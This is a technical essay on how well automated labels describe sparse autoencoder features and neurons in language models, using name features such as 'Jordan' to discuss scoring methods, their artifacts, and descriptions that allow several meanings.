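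"Jordan" causes the same confusion. One latent on Neuronpedia has the labels "mentions of the word 'Jordan'" and "mentions of the name 'Jordan'". The tokens it promotes include "Jordanian", "Peterson" and "Henderson", which fit the country, the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the footballer Jordan Henderson. This suggests that the latent's output carries information about several Jordans, but it doesn't show which of them activate the latent. Neuronpedia labels a latent in an earlier layer "proper nouns related to the name 'Jordan'", which could cover Amman and Air Jordan shoes, or only the string "Jordan".

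People sometimes write better labels than automatic methods do because they include the exceptions. For another GPT-2 feature, the automatic label on Neuronpedia is "proper names". A user's label lists "Jake", "Big" as part of a name, and, to a lesser extent, other first names from sports and the beginnings of surnames. The user's label is less tidy, but someone can check its predictions. The page gives no score for either label.

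Vague labels lose some points because some random passages also contain names. If 20% of random passages mention a person and the scorer accepts every passage with a name in it, the label "a specific person's name" would have 90% balanced accuracy on a feature that fires only on one name. Paulo and colleagues report a latent whose label begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts". That covers almost every noun, yet it scored 0.68 in detection and 0.56 in fuzzing.

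A stricter test is to ask a language model to write new passages from the label and check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that Neuronpedia described broadly as web development instructions. Passages written from that label didn't activate it at all, but passages written from a more specific label, which named the Dart programming language and some of its objects, activated it strongly. This is also a chosen example, but EleutherAI found that for a significant fraction of 300 labels, none of the sentences written from the label activated the feature. A language model asked for passages about "a notable person in sports" would probably write about someone like Serena Williams or Lionel Messi, and those passages wouldn't activate a feature for a less obvious athlete.

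This checks recall but barely tests precision. Passages written from the label "Michael Jordan" would activate the invented feature with 1,000 firings, but none would reveal the 600 look-alikes.

Recall is also hard to measure fairly because, as Templeton and colleagues found, it's difficult to produce an unbiased sample of text about a concept. As a basic check, they gave Claude the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language. That is encouraging, but the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article identifies its subject about as clearly as a text can. A passing reference to "the bridge" in a story about San Francisco would be a harder test. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) focuses on recall.

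*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-text labels with a structured language to reduce vagueness. The structured labels were as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent. For names, a fixed format could help most by making the labeler choose whether the feature responds to a string or a person.

### What a score measures besides the label

Even a high score from a careful scorer may be weak evidence that the label is accurate. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia for 500 random GPT-2 latents. The active passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. The wrong marks in the inactive passages almost never fell on the middle token. Chen therefore tried a rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked, ignoring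 the label and the text. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. If the wrong marks were instead spread at random, the rule would score 0.880. But a second rule uses only the number of marks, so its score of 0.969 doesn't depend on where they were. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* may have a similar problem. It centers its passages on the strongest activation and highlights every token above a threshold. If the test passages are highlighted the same way, the number of highlights alone would help predict the feature's activation.

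The scorers weren't necessarily using this pattern. They rarely made the same mistake as the middle-token rule in the few passages where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also tested 49 latents on passages cut at random points, where the position of the strongest activation provides no clue. One commercial model, Jev, had a simulation score of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 after Chen shuffled the labels among the latents, so the labels do contain information. But a balanced accuracy of 0.84 isn't evidence of this if a rule that ignores the label can do better, so researchers should report such a rule's score next to their own.

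The choice of passages also changes the score. Van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

This is close to 1 if each feature's score stays the same when the procedure changes, and close to 0 if one feature's score varies as much between procedures as scores vary between features.

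| What changed | Simulation, Pythia / Apertus | Detection, Pythia / Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia / Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| The text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| The model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

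Simulation and detection scores hardly changed when van der Ben and colleagues reworded a label, which is reassuring. But a new random draw of passages from the same collection changed simulation scores so much that the ten best latents in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. The average over all the latents stayed fairly stable. These scores can therefore be useful for comparing whole dictionaries on the same passages, and still be a poor way to decide whether one particular "Michael Jordan" label is right. (Reliability on this measure can also be low simply because the latents are all about equally good, so it shouldn't be read as the share of scores that are wrong.)

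A feature's label can depend on which text researchers search for its strongest activations. Chen credits this finding to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), in which Bolukbasi and colleagues studied an older language model. If a feature fires on every "Jordan", sports pages would suggest a label about the player, while Middle Eastern news would suggest one about the country. Each label could score well on new passages from the collection that produced it.

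Some differences between collections are legitimate, since a feature for a programming language will do better on code than on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found little agreement between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text, where such specialization is less likely to be the cause.

### Whether the strongest firings matter most

Templeton and colleagues think a feature's largest activations have the most effect on the model's behavior, which is the best defense of labels based on strong activations. An activation of 50 changes the reconstruction 50 times as much as an activation of 1. If the feature activates only very weakly on the look-alikes, a label that ignores them could still describe nearly everything the feature does.

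Templeton and colleagues tested how well labels fit texts at different activation strengths. For each of four latents, including the Golden Gate Bridge one, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating texts matched the label. The texts with the strongest activations all matched closely, and the match got worse as activations weakened. For example, a latent for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. Through-holes are a kind of passage, but they have nothing to do with trains or tunnels.

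They chose these four because their labels were straightforward, so other latents may do worse. Their ratings also measure how well the texts fit the labels, not how much each firing affects the model. Templeton and colleagues made a separate observation that is more relevant to the defense. They found that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make latents more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. This suggests the weakest firings aren't needed to copy the model's activations, although a small change in the copy could still matter for a particular prediction.

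Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured latents' effects on predictions directly. They selected latents whose vectors pointed to a clear group of related tokens. They set each latent to zero on the prompt that activated it most strongly and recorded the change in the model's score for the token most closely associated with that latent. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar-sized latents without a clear group of tokens. This is strong evidence that a latent's strongest activations affect predictions, but Liu and Deng didn't test whether weaker ones do too.

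Some evidence also goes against the defense. Choi and colleagues, whose labels are based on the passages with the strongest activations, report that the behavior they want to explain sometimes depends on neurons with activations below that range. They acknowledge that their labels might not describe the text in those cases.

A label that predicts a feature's activations well can also fail to predict its effects on the model's output. Chen cites a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, for this result about neurons, as do Paulo and colleagues. Paulo and colleagues tested it on latents in Gemma 2 9B by changing a latent's activation and checking whether a description predicted the resulting text. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more predictable effects than those with high scores. One latent made the model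 write words about reputation, but no simple description fitted the text that activated it.

To decide whether strong firings matter most, researchers would need to set a feature to zero on one token at a time, across its whole range, and measure how much the model's predictions change. They would also need to record whether each text fits the label. They could then weight every firing by its effect:

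weighted precision = total effect of the firings that fit the label / total effect of all firings

In the example with 1,000 firings, suppose each of the strongest 100 has an effect of 0.5, and the other 900 have equal effects.

| Effect of each weaker firing | Total effect on texts about the person | Total effect on all texts | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53 | 59 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 65 | 95 | 68% |
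| 0.5 | 200 | 500 | 40% |

The defense works well if a strong firing has 50 times the effect of a weak one, and much less well if it has 10 times the effect. The ratio probably differs between features. Even at the same activation, the effect could differ between the person and the look-alikes, because later layers may cancel a false match but pass on a true one.

Removing one firing at a time could underestimate the effect of weak firings, since many latents are active on every token and their small contributions can add up. A second test should set all the weak firings on a token to zero together. If the predictions barely change, labels for strong firings would be enough for most purposes. If they change a lot, the weak firings that those labels leave out are part of how the model works.

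## Explanations that allow several meanings, and the cost of a wrong label

A researcher who finds that a feature often fires on look-alikes doesn't have to choose between a label that ignores them and a vague one that covers everything. They can sort the firings into groups, describe each group and report its size. For an invented feature, the result might be:

| Description | Share of firings |
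|---|---|
| Michael Jordan, the basketball player | 40% |
| The kingdom of Jordan | 45% |
| The fragment "jord" in other words | 10% |
| Unexplained | 5% |

The share of firings that fits each description matters as much as the description itself, because without it a reader couldn't tell if 99% of the firings were about the player. Several research groups have automated the sorting and describing, but they leave the shares out of their main results.

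### PRISM: sorting the texts

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, begin with the texts that activate a feature. Their method works like this:

1. Run the model on web texts of 512 tokens and average the feature's activation over each text.
2. Take 1,000 texts spread over the top 1% of these averages.
3. Turn each text into a vector that represents its content, and sort the vectors into five clusters.
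4. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, the 20 most activating texts in each cluster, with the strongest tokens marked, and ask for a short description.

The researchers score a description by having Gemini write ten texts that fit it, then comparing the feature's activations on these texts and on 1,000 random ones. The score is the probability that a text written from the description activates the feature more than a random text does, so chance is 0.5. They tested about 60 features from each of four models. For GPT-2 XL, the single labels in the table come from OpenAI's 2023 method. The labels for the other models come from a later method that also considers how a feature affects the model's output.

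| Features | Best of five descriptions | Average of the five | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of the five descriptions scores clearly higher than the single label for both kinds of neuron. But picking the best of five raises the score even when the descriptions are worthless. When Kopf and colleagues gave the GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the average score was 0.52 and the best of five was 0.65, as high as the score for a real single label. The neurons' own descriptions scored much higher than the borrowed ones, so they do contain information. The average is still the fairer comparison with a single label, and by that measure PRISM matches the single label in GPT-2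 XL and scores lower in the other three models. Neither the average nor the best score measures whether five descriptions cover more of a feature's activity than one, which is the reason for having five.

PRISM is also poorly suited to names. It prompts Gemini to look for overarching concepts and not to quote words from the texts, so Gemini can't easily give "the token 'Swift'" as an answer. Sorting whole texts by content would probably put a concert review, a history of satire and an election report in different clusters, even if the feature responded to "Swift" in all three. A string feature would then seem to have several meanings.

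Averaging over 512 tokens causes another problem, because an activation of 50 on a single name becomes an average of about 0.1. This could partly explain why latents, which are inactive on most tokens, score lower than neurons. Kopf and colleagues conclude instead that neurons are easier to interpret reliably.

### NeuronScope: splitting the description

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits the description of a neuron instead of the texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. A second GPT-4o agent breaks these into sentences that each state one condition, such as "the neuron activates on the symbol '#'". A clustering program then groups similar sentences, and the most central sentence in each group becomes a draft description.

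A third GPT-4o agent rewrites each draft up to five times. In each round, it receives the earlier versions with their scores and proposes eight new ones, and the system keeps the best. The scores come from simulation, in which a smaller model predicts the neuron's activations.

Liu and colleagues applied NeuronScope to three models, using the 200 neurons that fired most often in each of four layers. The table gives averages over the layers.

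| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score without rewriting | Score with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Rewriting raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. If the researchers used the same text to choose the best version and to calculate its final score, some of that gain is luck.

The baseline, NeuronScope without its rewriting step, produces the same number of descriptions. The experiment therefore supports rewriting but doesn't test whether several descriptions predict a neuron better than one. Liu and colleagues do compare their lists with single descriptions from an earlier method, but only for a few neurons and without scores.

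One of these neurons, in layer 5 of Llama, responds to place names. The earlier description lists eight US cities, including Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla and Stillwater. NeuronScope lists three entries: the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and any town in the world. All eight cities are college towns. "US college towns" is shorter than either description and can be tested. If that description is right, the neuron should fire on Ithaca, New York, and much less on Las Vegas.

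### Whether a longer list is a better explanation

Adding a description to a list never reduces the number of firings the list covers. A list of 1,000 descriptions could cover 1,000 firings by quoting each text. So a longer list will always seem to fit better, whether or not the feature has several meanings.

Trying more descriptions and keeping the best has a similar effect. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had their agent rewrite a description up to four times and ranked all the versions on seven measures. A rewritten version came first for 79% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the rewriting, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and only 64% with GPT-4o mini. These win rates are weak evidence that rewriting helps, because if five versions were equally good, one of the four rewritten ones would come first 80% of the time.

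Researchers can make long lists earn their length by charging for each description:

score = share of firings covered − λ × number of descriptions

With λ = 0.05, the invented Jordan feature scores 0.35 when the explanation lists only the player, 0.75 when it adds the kingdom, and 0.80 when it also adds the fragment. Splitting the kingdom into "Jordan in the news" and "Jordan in travel guides" covers no more firings, so the score drops to 0.75. Choosing λ means judging how small a group can be and still warrant its own description.

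A second check is to test the list on new text. One NeuronScope description is for the word "combo" when it refers to pairing "rabadon" and "void staff", items in the video game *League of Legends*. This description probably comes from one or two passages and would match almost nothing in a new sample.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that extra explanations stop helping on new text. Its system begins with several competing explanations of a latent. GPT-5 writes sentences to test each explanation, then accepts, rejects or revises it after seeing the activations. On held-out text, the correlation between the final explanation's predictions and the real activations was 0.648 with five initial explanations, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen.

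Han and colleagues also compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's labeling method on ten features from each of four layers in three models. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, 67% of the sentences written from SAGE's descriptions strongly activated the feature, compared with 12% for Neuronpedia's. This test favors SAGE because SAGE accepts an explanation when sentences written from it activate the feature. The held-out correlations are better evidence, but they improved less. They rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in the same layer and did not improve in layer 11 of Qwen3-4B.

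Each description should also predict some firings that the others miss. NeuronScope's final list for one Llama neuron has six entries, including isolated symbols such as "#" in code, "#" at the start of a Python comment, and the first character of a comment line. In Python, these three mostly describe the same thing. A researcher could test each entry by removing it, and leave it out if coverage stays the same. Without this step, an average of 4.9 descriptions per neuron is weak evidence of how many meanings the neurons have.

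These checks all use text on which the feature fires. A list must also exclude text on which the feature doesn't fire. Otherwise, adding "any town in the world" to a list of cities would never fail a check.

### A correct list can leave the mechanism open

Han and colleagues describe a unit in an early layer of Qwen3-4B that fires on "Armstrong", "hamstring", "Darmstadt" and "amnesty", but not on "Amsterdam", "hamster" or "Ingolstadt". The unit comes from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output instead of reproducing its activations. Someone who had seen the unit fire only on texts about Neil Armstrong could easily mistake it for a feature about the astronaut.

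"Armstrong", "hamstring" and "Darmstadt" all contain "mst", but so do "Amsterdam" and "hamster", and "amnesty" doesn't. Shared letters therefore can't be the whole explanation. The tokenizer might split the first three words so that they share a token, and split "Amsterdam" differently. This would be quick to check, but "amnesty" would still need a separate explanation.

The same uncertainty applies to the list "the player; the kingdom; the fragment". Suppose two neurons both have a bias of −1 and an activation of 2 on all three kinds of text. The table shows where each neuron's input of 3 comes from.

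| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| The player | The token | Earlier words about basketball |
| The kingdom | The token | Earlier words about the Middle East |
| "Fjords" | The token | The token |

The example again requires "fjords" to share a token with some spelling of "Jordan". The list describes both neurons correctly, even though neuron A has one mechanism, which detects a string, and neuron B has three.

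A researcher could tell them apart by dividing up the input. The residual stream x is a running total, so if we ignore the rescaling that most models apply first,

w · x = w · (token embedding) + w · (attention outputs) + w · (feed-forward outputs)

Removing the embedding's contribution would stop neuron A from activating on all three texts, but would stop neuron B only on "fjords". The test is less conclusive in later layers, because an attention or feed-forward output may also depend on the token. Tests like this would make it easier to assess Nick Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, since a shared word can make three functions look like one.

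### Describing a feature by what it writes

A feature writes the same vector whatever activates it, so we can't use the vector to tell apart the meanings listed for that feature. But we can use it to distinguish two features that fire on the same tokens. Suppose two features both fire on "Jordan" in match reports. One raises the probability of "Bulls" and "dunk", so it seems to contribute information about the player. The other raises the probability of "ian", which would complete "Jordanian", so it seems to contribute information about the string.

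Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared descriptions based on inputs and outputs. The input-based method showed a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly. One output-based method multiplied the feature's writing vector v by the matrix U that the model uses to score possible next tokens:

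token scores = U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before this step. GPT-4o mini then wrote a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other output-based method fixed the feature at a high activation on 32 random prompts and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

The researchers tested each description against the feature's inputs and outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers turned up the feature and two random features in separate runs. A judge model then had to pick which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the description, so random guessing would succeed one time in three.

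Each kind of description did better on the matching test. For Llama 3.1 neurons, 85.6% of the input-based descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71.2% and 74% for the two output-based methods. For latents in Gemma 2's residual stream, 49.2% of the input-based descriptions passed the output test, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for the output-based methods. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests.

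Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read pairs of descriptions for 100 Gemma 2 features. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of the pairs, and the output-based one was more general in 23%. In another 23%, they complemented each other. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war". The remaining 13% had no clear connection. The study included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

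Output-based descriptions can also help find a name that is missing from the text sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data and wrote prompts from the tokens those latents promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9% of the feed-forward ones. In most of the successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the start-of-text marker. A latent for an obscure person might look dead just because the person's name isn't in the sample.

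How well this works depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng found that almost no latents in the first layers had writing vectors that pointed to a coherent group of output tokens, but over half did in the last layer. Many reading vectors matched a coherent group of input tokens in the first layers, but hardly any did after the first third of the model. For an early "Jordan" latent, it would therefore be better to compare the reading vector with the token embeddings. If "Jordan", "jordan" and "JORDAN" score highest, the latent is probably a string feature.

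A latent can also affect where later tokens attend without promoting any recognizable word. If a feature marks a name so that attention heads retrieve facts about it, the list of tokens it promotes could easily be meaningless. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) proposes classifying features by whether they are more sensitive to the input or have more effect on the output, which would help researchers choose the right kind of description.

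### Using a name feature to find mentions

How much harm a wrong label does depends on how someone uses it. Suppose a researcher wants to find all 100 mentions of Michael Jordan in 10 million tokens of text. The feature fires on 90% of the mentions and only 0.01% of all other tokens.

| | Tokens | Share on which the feature fires | Firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the player | 100 | 90% | 90 |
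| Everything else | 9,999,900 | 0.01% | about 1,000 |

Only 90 of the feature's 1,090 activations are correct, a precision of about 8%, even though the feature is inactive on 99.99% of the text it should ignore. Its balanced accuracy is about 95% because that measure gives the 100 mentions the same total weight as the 10 million other tokens.

If p is the share of tokens that mention the person, r the share of mentions on which the feature fires, and f the share of other tokens on which it fires, then

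precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When mentions are rare, f has to be extremely small. For a precision of 50%, the feature could fire on only about one other token in 111,000. For 90%, it could fire on one in a million. The same feature would do much better on a basketball forum. If the 10 million tokens contained 10,000 mentions and f stayed the same, precision would be 90%. (It might not stay the same, since a forum could contain more look-alikes.)

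At one minute per alarm, checking all 1,090 would take about 18 hours. That may be acceptable if missing a mention would have serious consequences. The false alarms are a much worse problem if the researcher acts on the label without checking, for instance by switching off the feature wherever it fires to remove information about Jordan from the model's output. For every 90 mentions changed, this would also alter the model's processing of about 1,000 other tokens.

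An accurate list of a feature's meanings can reduce false alarms without changing the feature. Suppose 750 of the false alarms are about the kingdom of Jordan, 150 are fragments and 100 are unexplained. A perfect filter for the kingdom and the fragments would leave 90 true alarms and 100 false ones, raising precision to 47%. Requiring a second feature to fire could also help, but not if it responds to the same unrelated text. For mentions that include Michael Jordan's full name, an ordinary text search would probably work better than either method. A feature is more useful for references that omit his name, such as "the Bulls' number 23", so researchers should measure its accuracy on those separately.

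A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have about a 10% chance of containing one of these false alarms. But among 100 randomly chosen firings of the feature, only about eight would be about the player.
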